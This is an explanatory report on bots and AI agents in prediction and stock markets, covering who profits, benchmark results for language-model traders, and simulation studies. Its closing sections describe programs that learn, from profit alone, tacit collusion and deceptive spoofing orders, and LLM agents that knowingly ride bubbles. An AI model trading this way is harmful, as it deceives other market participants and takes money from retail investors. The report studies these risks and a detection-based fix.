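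The SEC is also reconsidering the rules behind the cap. On the day of the postponement, it proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, according to TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule*. Brokers could then more easily avoid an exchange that charges high fees or delays orders, though Canada's experience suggests that their behavior might not change much. Canada's regulator removed Alpha's equivalent protection as a condition of approving its delay. Chen and colleagues found that this had little effect on where brokers sent orders, since brokers still had a duty to seek the best overall result for their customers.

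If the lower cap takes effect, rebates will have to shrink, because the fees pay for them. Brokers would then have less reason to choose an exchange for its rebate, which could reduce their conflicts of interest. Trading might not become much cheaper, however. A maker who loses 20 cents of rebate on 100 shares may ask for a slightly higher price, which would offset what the taker saved on the fee. Lower fees would also make it slightly cheaper to take outdated offers, which could make races a little more profitable.

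## Who wins when bots and people trade on prediction markets?

A small number of automated accounts make much of the money on prediction markets. Most people lose, and so do most bots. The best evidence comes from Polymarket, which settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see what each account, or "wallet", bought, when, and at what price. Each contract eventually pays $1 or nothing, so researchers can also calculate whether a purchase was worth its price, which is much harder with a company's shares. Polymarket's main American rival, Kalshi, does not publish results for individual users.

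### A few accounts take most of the profit

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades, worth $67 billion in total, from 2.48 million wallets. About 69% of traders lost money, according to Bloomberg's account of the research (Silverman, Popper and Patino, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*). The top 1% of profitable users, fewer than 8,000 wallets, took 76.5% of the profits.

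The volume figure overstates how much money was at stake. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used the same trades and found that buyers paid only $24.6 billion. Polymarket usually counts each contract as $1 of volume, even if the buyer paid five cents, which probably explains most of the difference.

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly acted as makers, posting offers and waiting, while unsuccessful traders mostly acted as takers. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a maker offers to buy the contract at 58 cents and sell it at 62. A person who buys at 62 cents loses an average of two cents to the maker.

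Makers can still lose to better-informed traders, as fast firms on Nasdaq often did. Makers may do better on Polymarket because more of the takers are casual bettors. But a casual bettor who started posting offers would not necessarily profit. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that people who bought long shots lost money even when they posted the offers themselves.

Buying long shots is a common way to lose money. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents. The estimated loss on long shots is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few events that attracted a lot of money. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted every event equally, long shots gained 4.1%.

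Other sources also suggest that most users lose money. In a survey reported in Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026), nearly eight in ten users said they had. Futurism's *Getting Hosed* reports that Kalshi told the *Wall Street Journal* it has 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one, which means about 74% are unprofitable. The losses are often small. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks in 2026 and found that the typical one lost less than $2.

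A large share of traders can lose money without anyone exploiting them. If 100 people each buy a different one-cent contract at a fair price, about 99 will lose their cent and one will gain 99 cents. To find out whether bots take money from people, researchers have to compare the two groups' total gains and losses.

### How people can be right more often and still lose

Joshua Della Vedova, a professor at the University of San Diego's business school, compared the results of bots and retail traders using 222 million trades. He classified a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in all. Quantpedia's summary, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, reports that bots made $133 million while retail traders lost money, even though retail traders picked the winning side slightly more often (51.3% of the time, compared with 49.9% for bots).

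The price each group paid explains the result. A trader who buys contracts at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes five cents per contract on average. A trader who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses five cents.

Retail traders tended to buy late, after the price had risen. Casual traders bought about three days before the outcome was settled, while bots bought more than eight days before. Della Vedova attributes about 70% of the bots' advantage to this difference in timing. The rest came from better order placement, including posting offers instead of paying the spread.

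Silverman and colleagues applied the same test to every wallet active since the beginning of 2025. The bots made a net profit of $131 million, and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. The typical bot made 89 trades on each active day, compared with 2.2 for other accounts.

The $131 million in losses was spread very unevenly across roughly two million wallets. The average was about $65 per wallet, but almost half of all wallets made or lost less than $10, and more than 100,000 lost at least $1,000.

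Most of the bots also lost money. Pew similarly found that the typical account that made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost around $140. Of these accounts, 33% lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained that much. Someone who connects a bot to a prediction market therefore can't expect to profit just because bots as a group do.

Della Vedova concludes that "execution, not forecasting" determines who profits, but this follows partly from how the paper defines execution. Suppose news raises an event's chance from 50% to 85%. One trader reads it first and buys at 50 cents, and another buys later at 85 cents. If the event happens, both picked the right side, so Della Vedova's method attributes the first trader's larger profit to execution, even though that trader got the better price by learning the news sooner.

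The 51.3% figure also doesn't show that people forecast better than bots, because anyone can be right more often by buying favorites. A person who only buys contracts at a fair price of 90 cents will be right about 90% of the time but only break even on average.

Della Vedova argues that rules against unequal information may miss much of what retail traders lose, and that brokers' duty to seek good prices for customers is more relevant. That duty could save a customer from paying 62 cents when somebody else is selling at 61, but it could not help a customer who buys five days after the price has risen.

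Because Polymarket's records are public, a person or an AI agent can try to copy the winners. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested this in October 2026. Simulated copying made $44.18, but copying with real money lost $3.04. Both sums are tiny, and the results are not directly comparable because the real trades began six days after the simulation. Still, the test illustrates a basic problem with copying, which is that the copier buys after the winner, often at a worse price.

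### Do the winners make prices more accurate?

Researchers at London Business School and Yale credit about 3% of traders with most of Polymarket's accuracy. These traders were responsible for most price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. They tended to react first to news and to push prices towards the eventual outcome. The Jerusalem Post reports that the working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, by Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

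This fits Della Vedova's finding that early buyers profit, although he emphasizes the price buyers got, while Gómez-Cram and colleagues emphasize what traders knew. The 3% and market makers together captured just over 30% of the gains, according to Stephanie's *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds*. Some of the other winners were probably lucky. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well in one month were only modestly more likely to do well in the next, and that even this might not reflect skill.

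The study sorted traders by skill, not by whether they used software. Some of the 3% may be people who know a lot about politics or football, and many bots are unskilled, so the study cannot show how much less accurate prices would be without bots.

Inside information probably explains only part of the gains. Akey and colleagues concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the performance of the most successful accounts. Stephanie reports that suspected insiders moved prices faster than others did, but only in isolated events. Insiders may matter more in some kinds of market. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time, which it treats as a sign of insider trading.

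Arbitrageurs improve prices without forecasting anything. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimated that they had made about $40 million on Polymarket from contracts whose prices were inconsistent with one another. In the simplest case, "yes" on a single question costs 45 cents and "no" costs 50, so a trader can buy both for 95 cents and be certain of receiving $1.

The other kind of arbitrage involves related questions. Suppose a contract on a team reaching the final costs 35 cents, and a contract *against* the same team winning the tournament costs 60. Buying both costs 95 cents. The first contract pays if the team wins the tournament, the second pays if it doesn't reach the final, and both pay if it loses the final.

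Software has a clear advantage in finding inconsistent prices, since a simple comparison of two markets with ten conditions each could require about a million checks. The people who posted the inconsistent offers lose money to arbitrageurs, but later traders get more consistent prices. Adding the arbitrageurs' $40 million to the bots' $131 million would be misleading, because the figures cover different periods and many arbitrageurs probably count as bots.

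### What do ordinary users lose on Kalshi?

Kalshi's data show which side of each trade was the maker and which was the taker, but not who the traders were. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) uses these data to examine 46,282 contracts up to April 2025. After fees, the average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, and takers bought more of them than makers did.

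These averages give a five-cent contract as much weight as a 95-cent one, so an average return of −31% does not mean that takers lost 31% of their money. Suppose a taker buys "yes" for five cents, the maker buys "no" for 95, and the event does not happen. The taker loses five cents, a return of −100%, and the maker gains the same five cents, a return of about 5%. Buyers of long shots therefore pull the average down sharply.

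The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, analyzed more than 400 million trades for *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). It estimated that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, including $371.6 million on sports.

The institute treated every taker as a retail trader, but some takers are professionals, including bots that look for outdated offers. If those professionals made money, retail takers lost more than $583.5 million. Some retail traders also post offers, and the estimate leaves out their results. The estimate therefore measures takers' losses well but ordinary people's losses only roughly.

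The American Prospect describes another study, in which takers on Kalshi lost an average of 1.12% per trade and makers gained the same percentage. In Kalshi's early days, before it had institutional market makers, takers came out ahead. The arrival of professionals could explain the reversal. But the Roosevelt Institute also notes that the number of users surged after a court allowed election contracts in 2024, and the newcomers may have been worse at betting than earlier users.

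Kalshi denies that its customers are betting against a house. Its spokeswoman, Elisabeth Diana, told NPR that market makers have no competitive advantage. She said "a house has monopoly pricing power", whereas market makers compete with thousands of others (Michigan Public, 2026). Kalshi also rejected a report by analysts at Citizens that its users lose proportionately more than customers of sports betting apps.

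Kalshi is right that competition makes a difference. A casino can set its own odds, but a market maker who offers a bad price will lose business to one who offers a better one. This limits how much makers can charge through the spread. But competition doesn't stop a maker with a better forecast or a faster computer from taking money from people who have neither.

The number of makers may also overstate the competition between them. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) found that the top 1% of maker addresses on Polymarket supplied 84.1% of makers' volume. Kalshi has its own trading arm, Kalshi Trading, which may be on the other side of a customer's bet. This gives the company a conflict of interest, as it does for the racetracks that own betting platforms for syndicates.

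Outsiders now find it harder to check these claims. In May 2026, the data company Dune closed its free tables of Kalshi trades and began charging $40,000 for access, days after Sportico used them to report that retail bettors lost $117 million on combination bets in four months. Dune denied any connection between the article and the change. Kalshi still offers the raw data, but the Roosevelt Institute says there is too much of it for an ordinary computer to handle.

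### How reliable are the tests for bots?

Nobody has a list of which Polymarket wallets are bots, so researchers infer it from how the wallets trade. In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, Dune's Armani (2026) used a stricter test than Della Vedova's. A "heavy bot" made at least 10,000 trades in a month, on at least 20 days and in at least 20 different hours of the day. Few people could trade that often and at so many hours by hand. An "active bot" made at least 1,000 trades, on at least ten days.

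By this test, bots accounted for 55% of the trading volume in contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over five minutes, and 62% in 15-minute contracts. Their share was 31% in contracts lasting four hours or more. In the five-minute contracts, 6,189 bots made 56 million trades, about 9,000 each, while 43,898 casual accounts made fewer than four trades each.

Armani tested only takers, so these figures leave out bots that post offers but never accept them. Della Vedova's test can include makers, but it may also count busy people as bots, since someone who bets 20 times a week would pass 1,000 trades within a year. People can also place orders with one tap in a chat app, which can look like automation even though they make every decision.

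Identifying bots by their number of trades can also distort the comparison of profits. A trader who quickly loses everything may never reach the 1,000 trades needed to count as a bot, while a successful one keeps going. Even if both used the same software, only the successful trader would count as a bot, which would make bots look more profitable than they are.

One person can also use several wallets, and several people can share one. If someone buys "yes" for 60 cents with one wallet and "no" for 40 cents with another, they break even, but the records show one winner and one loser. Wash trading, in which users trade with themselves or with partners to create the appearance of activity, adds to the problem. Columbia University researchers estimated that it made up an average of 25% of Polymarket trading over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial'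 Activity, Study Finds* (2025). Silverman and colleagues think wash trading has little effect on the profit figures, since wash traders do not hold positions for long. But it could lead researchers to mistake people chasing platform rewards for trading bots.

These tests don't separate AI agents from simple scripts, because a script that compares two prices and an agent that reads the news leave the same kind of record. An agent that researches elections and places three bets a week would count as a retail trader under both tests. The $131 million is therefore mostly evidence about high-volume programs. Agents that trade infrequently may be among the winners or losers in the retail group.

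### Fees and delays against fast traders

On 7 January 2026, Polymarket began charging takers a fee on short crypto contracts. Bots had been watching cryptocurrency prices on large exchanges and buying on Polymarket before its odds caught up, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. Polymarket extended the fees to some sports in February and to politics and other subjects in March. Armani calculated that in 83 days the fees raised $23.7 million, of which Polymarket passed 20% to 25% on to makers.

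The fee per contract is

rate × price × (1 − price)

with a rate of 0.04 for politics, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026). A 50-cent contract therefore carries a fee of one cent. This is the highest fee per contract, and Finance Magnates reports that the bots traded when the odds were near 50-50. A bot that buys at 50 cents when the contract is worth 50.5 would now lose money, but one that finds a contract worth 55 would still make four cents.

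As a percentage of the amount paid, the fee is highest on long shots. The fee is 0.36 cents on both a 10-cent and a 90-cent contract, which is 3.6% of the first price and 0.4% of the second. Kalshi's taker fee had the same form, with a rate of 0.07, in the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied. Both platforms therefore charge the highest percentage fees on long shots, where retail traders already tend to do badly.

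Polymarket introduced fees in different categories at different times, so Qin and Yang estimated the fees' effect by comparing categories that already had them with those that did not yet. Spreads widened by about 0.8 cents in their main sample, which excludes the short crypto contracts. Takers' orders became more one-sided, both in that sample and in the crypto contracts. Qin and Yang take this as a sign that casual traders left and better-informed ones stayed. Wash trading fell by about 0.04 percentage points.

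The size of the effect on spreads is doubtful. The median spread rose only from 0.67 cents in 2025 to 0.78 cents in 2026, so an increase of 0.8 cents would exceed the entire median spread. Qin and Yang warn that their method makes the estimates look more precise than they are. They also found that orders had already been changing before the fees began. The direction is still plausible and resembles what happened when Canada charged trading firms for messages. Armani expected the payments to makers to narrow spreads but did not measure whether they did.

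Polymarket has also delayed takers' orders. The delay was once 500 milliseconds, but traders noticed early in 2026 that it had disappeared without announcement, according to a report republished by MEXC. By June, takers in short-term crypto and finance markets faced a 250-millisecond delay. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that from 5 June they could no longer cancel an order during that time. Previously, a bot could send an order to see how others reacted, then withdraw it before it traded.

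A quarter-second delay gives a maker's software time to cancel an outdated offer, but a person who posted the offer by hand would probably still be too slow. The delay therefore mainly protects automated makers from automated takers. People may benefit indirectly if those makers offer better prices, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

Crypto.com delays customers' sports bets on its prediction market by three seconds but does not delay market makers' orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). Suppose a customer tries to buy a contract on a football team from a market maker for 60 cents. If the team scores during the delay, the maker can withdraw the offer. If the other team scores, the maker can leave the offer in place, and the customer may pay 60 cents for a contract now worth 40. The delay protects makers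 from people in the stadium who see a goal before the television audience does, but it also exposes customers watching at home to these losses.

Making contracts last longer might also protect people from price manipulation. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract gives traders a reason to push Bitcoin's price up or down just before the contract settles. Someone who holds "up" contracts can buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift the price to the level at which they pay out. Unchained describes research that identified 821 traders, out of roughly 243,000 who traded the contract, who profited in periods with this pattern. They made $8.2 million in those periods and broke even in the rest, and retail traders bore 93% of the losses.

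The pattern was much weaker in 15-minute contracts than in five-minute ones, so the researchers recommend a longer settlement window. Contract length apparently mattered more for this kind of manipulation than bots' share of trading, which was higher in the 15-minute contracts.

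## How do AI agents behave as traders?

In tests in 2025, AI agents built on language models sometimes beat a simple index investment and sometimes fell well short of it. None of the tests ran long enough to separate skill from luck. Researchers have learned more from simulated markets with many trading programs. Some groups of programs inflated bubbles, and others kept their profits high without agreeing to do so. Individual programs discovered market manipulation because it was profitable. Very few of these experiments included people, so they are a better guide to what agents can do than to how often agents will do it in real markets.

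### Can language models beat the market?

A fair test of a trading agent has to use recent prices, because older ones may be in the language model's training data. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 could describe how Apple's share price had moved in 2021 without looking anything up. The study therefore tested 13 models on prices from 3 March to 30 June 2025, which were too recent to be in their training data. Each model started with an imaginary $100,000 and could trade the shares of 20 large American companies once a day, using prices, company figures and recent news.

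An investor who split the money equally among the 20 companies on the first day and then made no more trades would have gained 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, led by Qwen3-235B-Think with 2.5%. GPT-5 gained 0.3%, and OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.8%. The paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to beat the passive investor, which doesn't match these results.

However, the successful models' small lead could have been luck. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Kimi K2 gained 1.9% on average, 1.5 percentage points more than the passive investor, but the standard deviation between its runs was 1.7 points. The test also left out trading costs, which an agent that trades every day pays many times. In a further comparison, every model did worse than the passive investor from January to April 2025, when shares fell, and better from May to August, when they rose.

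*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models live prices and let them search for news. The models traded American and Chinese shares from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and cryptocurrencies from 1 to 14 November. The table shows how much each model gained or lost.

| Model | American shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.56% | +1.31% | −14.80% |
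| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.11% | +0.84% | −15.30% |
| GPT-5 | +1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |
| Market index | +1.87% | +1.65% | −14.30% |

Three of the six models tested beat the American index, one beat the cryptocurrency index, and none beat the Chinese one. MiniMax-M2 finished almost eight percentage points ahead of the American index, but its portfolio was so volatile that a gain or loss of about 8% would have been ordinary over the five and a half weeks of the test. With six models, one was also quite likely to have a lucky run.

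The agents' records show that their results depended heavily on a few pieces of news. On 10 October, DeepSeek-V3.1 found news of President Trump's threat of "massive tariffs" on Chinese goods, cut technology companies from about 99% of its American portfolio to 70%, and avoided much of that day's sharp fall. Two weeks later, having moved into banks and energy companies, it relied on a single article about a slow rise in Chinese shares and missed a rally.

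*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and found that models with high scores on general benchmarks did not necessarily trade better, and that success in one market did not carry over to another. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added simulated manipulation to cryptocurrency prices and concluded that current agents "lack genuine market adaptation".

AI companies have since replaced most of the models tested in StockBench and AI-Trader. The newer models may trade better, though general ability was a poor predictor of returns in these tests. A better model also helps its user less if the traders on the other side have upgraded too.

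### Crypto agents with real money

Crypto projects began selling the public a stake in AI trading in late 2024, so there is a longer record with real money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined 11 projects whose trading funds are visible on a public blockchain. By early 2026, the funds had paper gains of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had bought the projects' own tokens had a combined loss of $191.7 million. The top 1% of the profitable wallets took 81.4% of all the gains.

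These losses do not measure how well the agents traded, because the buyers owned a token, not a share of the fund, and the token's price depended mostly on how many other people wanted it. The token of the largest project, ai16z, peaked at a total value of $2.7 billion, more than 100 times the most that the project's fund ever held.

It is unclear whether AI made the trades. In a wider sample of ten projects, only three actively traded with pooled money. Yu and colleagues could see those trades but not whether a program or a person had initiated them. The team behind ai16z's software told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. All three researchers have ties to the crypto industry, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

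### Does having an agent close the gap?

An agent can save a retail customer from some common mistakes. Casual traders on Polymarket lost money mainly because they bought late and paid the spread. An agent can watch prices all day and post offers instead of accepting other people's. But professionals can do this too, usually with better data, faster connections and lower fees. Most of the high-volume bots on Polymarket lost money, so automation alone is not enough to make trading profitable.

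Reading the news quickly helps an agent only if the price has not already moved. Suppose a company's results raise the value of its shares from $10 to $11. High-frequency traders may push the price to $11 within a second. Even an agent that understands the report perfectly will pay about $11 if it takes 20 seconds to read it, or perhaps $11.10 if other customers' agents have just bought for the same reason.

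An agent may also be easier to predict than its owner. A trading firm could rent the language model the agent runs on, show it thousands of headlines and learn which ones make it buy. When a similar headline appeared, the firm could buy first and sell to the customers' agents a few seconds later. This is a possibility rather than an observed practice, but it would be cheap to try, because many customers' agents probably run on the same few models.

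Agents can also overlook the incentives of the companies they deal with. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play buyers and expert sellers in a market that works like car repair. Each buyer has a small or a big problem but cannot tell which. A basic repair costs the seller 2, while a thorough one costs 6 and is the only way to fix a big problem.

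Suppose the basic repair costs the seller 2 and the thorough one costs 6. A seller who charges 3 and 5 for them loses money on the thorough repair, so the buyer should expect the basic one whatever the problem is. A seller who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. The GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked for low prices and did not consider which repair was more profitable for the seller. Cheating continued over 16 rounds unless Erlei and Meub gave the sellers a goal that included the buyers' welfare.

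Retail investors face a similar problem with brokers. An agent that picked the broker with the lowest commission might miss the rebates that broker earns for sending orders to a particular exchange.

An agent is therefore likely to help customers most by preventing avoidable errors, such as paying too much to trade. It is much less likely to help them pick shares that will beat the market. If customers trade more often because the agent makes trading easier, they could lose more than before.

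### What happens when people and programs trade together?

*Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes an early experiment at IBM in which people and simple bidding programs traded in the same order book. The programs consistently made larger gains than the people.

This surprised the researchers, because both groups had captured nearly all the available gains in earlier experiments where they traded only among themselves. Prices in the mixed market also stayed far from the level that would balance supply and demand, although they had reliably settled there in those earlier experiments. A market of programs alone may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once people join it, and the same may be true of the newer simulations.

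People may also trade differently just because they expect programs to be present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) tested this in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* by changing only what the participants expected. Bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought algorithms might be trading. Telling people that agents are in a market could therefore change prices even if the agents do very little.

Neither experiment used language models. The best recent experiments with language models had no human traders, and the papers reporting them list markets with both as an open question.

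### Language models that inflate bubbles

Ouyang and Sui filled simulated markets with copies of 14 language models in *Dissecting AI Trading* (April 2026). In the simplest version, 20 copies of the same model each received 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period. Each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 per period, averaging 0.7, and they bought back every share for 14 after 20 periods. A share was worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend equaled the interest on 14 units of cash. The agents' instructions included this calculation.

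Even so, the average price rose above 14 and later fell back, as it often does when people take part in such experiments. Results varied widely between models. Copies of DeepSeek V3 priced the shares almost perfectly. In markets made up of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically off by more than 10. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version, made almost no errors.

The agents also showed two well-known human biases. They sold shares that had gained value too readily and held on to those that had lost value, which is called the disposition effect. They also expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise in one period, agents raised their forecasts of growth over the next ten periods by roughly four to six percentage points.

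Human investors often fail to act on their forecasts because they are busy or unsure. The agents acted on theirs more consistently, so a mistaken forecast was more likely to lead to a mistaken order. During bubbles, some agents identified the price as too high, but their notes described plans to keep buying and sell to someone else before it fell.

Mixing two models in one market sometimes shrank the bubble. In other pairings, the more sensible model seems to have been drawn into the bubble, and prices were about as wrong as when the worse model traded alone.

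The agents' instructions strongly affected the share price. The average price was about 17 with the standard instructions, about 22 when Ouyang and Sui told the agents to chase trends, and below 15 when they told the agents to rely on the share's underlying value. A broker could build that last instruction into its own agent, but a customer who connects an outside agent could tell it to chase trends instead.

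The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The tested models' training data also includes descriptions of human biases and of this type of experiment, so the agents may have been imitating the behavior described there, although that would not make the bubbles less harmful to anyone trading with them.

### Why similar agents may move together

Traders herd when they copy one another instead of using their own information. Suppose traders act in turn, and each receives a private clue about whether a share is worth buying and can see what the earlier traders did. If the first two buy, the third may buy as well, even if their own clue suggests they shouldn't. The fourth then learns nothing from the third trader's choice, and may copy it. Economists call this an information cascade.

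*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models took a test that researchers had earlier given to finance professionals. The models followed their own clues 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders base decisions on others' trades instead of their own clues, affected at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. But when the experimenters gave the models explicit guidance on maximizing profit, they started to cascade when it was profitable. Financial firms and retail customers are likely to give their agents the same goal.

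Agents can also make the same trade without copying anyone. Suppose 1,000 customers' agents read a worrying headline, and each has a 50% chance of selling. If they decide independently, the number that sell will almost always be between 450 and 550, and buyers can prepare for roughly that many. If they all run on one model that interprets the headline the same way, none might sell, or all 1,000 might.

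Similarity among agents is harmful mainly when their shared judgment is wrong. Twenty copies of DeepSeek V3 agreed on the right price, while 20 copies of GPT-4o Mini drove it far too high. A varied group would probably have performed somewhere between the two. Regulators cannot know in advance which kind of model will become popular, so they have some reason to prefer variety.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also describes how, in theory, agents that have nothing in common could come to move together. If agents consult one another, and the rules for doing so make them defer more under stress, they may behave independently in calm markets and then start moving together in a crisis. Tests run only in calm conditions would not detect this.

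In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated trading by agents at brokers, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026). Only about half a percent of Robinhood's customers had agent accounts that September. For now, a shared mistake by retail agents seems more likely to disturb a small company's shares or a crypto token than the whole stock market.

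### How programs can learn to collude

The best-known evidence of tacit collusion in trading comes from programs much simpler than language models. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few programs receive an asset's true value and trade it repeatedly. Some other investors trade at random, and others respond only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the programs' and random traders' orders, but not who placed them.

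An informed trader can make more money by buying more shares, but informed traders can all make less if they all do this. Suppose two programs know that a share priced at $10 is worth $12, and that each share they buy raises the price both pay by one cent. If each buys 50 shares, the price is $11.00 and each makes $50. If one buys 70 instead, the price is $11.20, so that program makes $56 and the other makes $40. If both buy 70, the price is $11.40 and each makes $42.

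In a single round, each program does better by buying 70 shares, whatever the other does. This competition brings the price closer to the share's real value of $12. If both buy fewer, they earn more than if both buy 70, but the price stays further from $12, and anyone who sells to them receives $11.00 instead of $11.40.

The programs in the simulation used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each possible trade is in each situation. After a trade, it updates one entry:

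new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight given to the latest result, and ρ is how much future profit counts compared with present profit. The program usually picks the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often over time. It cannot communicate with its rivals and has no information about their strategies.

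Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to hold back in two ways. In one, which arose when there was little random trading and many investors responded only to the price, the programs reacted to the previous price. They traded cautiously unless it had moved a lot, which suggested that somebody had traded aggressively. Then they all traded aggressively for a while. In the example, buying 70 shares would bring a program an extra $6 once but cost it $8 in the next round, when each program would make $42 instead of $50.

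The programs learned this punishment themselves. They began by trading at random, and aggressive trades earned the most against random opponents. All the programs then traded aggressively, which reduced their profits. By experimenting occasionally, they learned that cautious trading earned more after a moderate price move, because the other programs tended to be cautious then too. After a large move, aggressive trading still earned the most. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

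With more random trading, the programs could no longer infer from the price what the others had done, and this pattern broke down. They still traded cautiously, but because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program estimates that an aggressive trade makes $42 and a cautious one $40. Random orders then turn one aggressive trade into a $58 loss. If α is 0.1 and we ignore future profits, the estimate for aggressive trades falls to 0.9 × $42 − 0.1 × $58, or $32. The program switches to cautious trades and may never correct that estimate, even though the loss was just bad luck.

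If the trade had made $142 instead, the estimate would have risen to $52, but the program would have kept trading aggressively, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. The effect of bad luck therefore lasts longer than that of good luck. Bad luck also affects aggressive trades more, because they expose the program to larger losses. When every program mistakenly gives up aggressive trading after bad luck, they all earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

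In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less information. The March 2025 version of the paper found that when the programs punished one another, most of their extra profits came from investors who responded only to the price, and when the programs had mislearned, most came from investors who traded at random. Retail participants could belong to either group.

The two routes to collusion also respond differently to the amount of random trading. When there was less of it, punishment became easier, so collusion sustained by punishment increased, but collusion that resulted from bad learning decreased. Adding competitors reduced both kinds. Encouraging more firms to compete therefore looks safer than trying to make prices less noisy.

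### How far does the collusion result reach?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs had no agreement and no intention of doing wrong. This objection is reasonable and may matter in court, but the other investors in the simulation still get worse prices.

A more serious doubt is whether real trading firms would behave like the programs in the simulation. Dou and colleagues gave every program the same algorithm and settings, which they say makes collusion easier but is not strictly necessary for it. Real firms might come close to this uniformity if they built their systems on similar models. But a firm with a better algorithm could profit by trading against firms that trade cautiously.

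Dou and colleagues think this is unlikely, because rivals would upgrade in response and everyone's profits would shrink. That prospect might deter an established firm that shares in the profits, but it would not deter a newcomer with no such profits to lose.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning programs also often need a very long time to learn, and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models do not need this training because they already have general knowledge of business and strategy. Erlei and Meub report that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer observed signs of tacit collusion among language models too. Those agents were setting prices for products in a market where each seller can see what the others charge. Traders in a financial market see only a price that combines everyone's orders, so the result may not apply there.

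### Programs that discover spoofing

A program can also learn to deceive other traders without being told to. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) placed a simple learning program in a simulated stock market and rewarded it only for profit. The program learned that spoofing other traders with false orders was the most profitable strategy. Mizuta (2020) obtained a similar result in *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful strategies and varies them. The algorithm learned to manipulate the market, although its designer had not intended it to.

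These results depend on how the other traders in the simulation behave. Spoofing is profitable only if they treat the false orders as real, so a program won't be rewarded for learning it if they ignore orders that tend to disappear. The simulations therefore show that a profit goal can lead to spoofing, but not how often it would on a real exchange, where other traders adapt and regulators look for suspicious cancellations.

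Byrd also found a partial solution. He trained a second program to recognize spoofing and reduced the trader's reward whenever its behavior resembled spoofing. The trader avoided spoofing and still made a profit, although a smaller one. Because this method reduces a firm's profit, the firm may need a legal reason to use it. A separate question is whether regulators would have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

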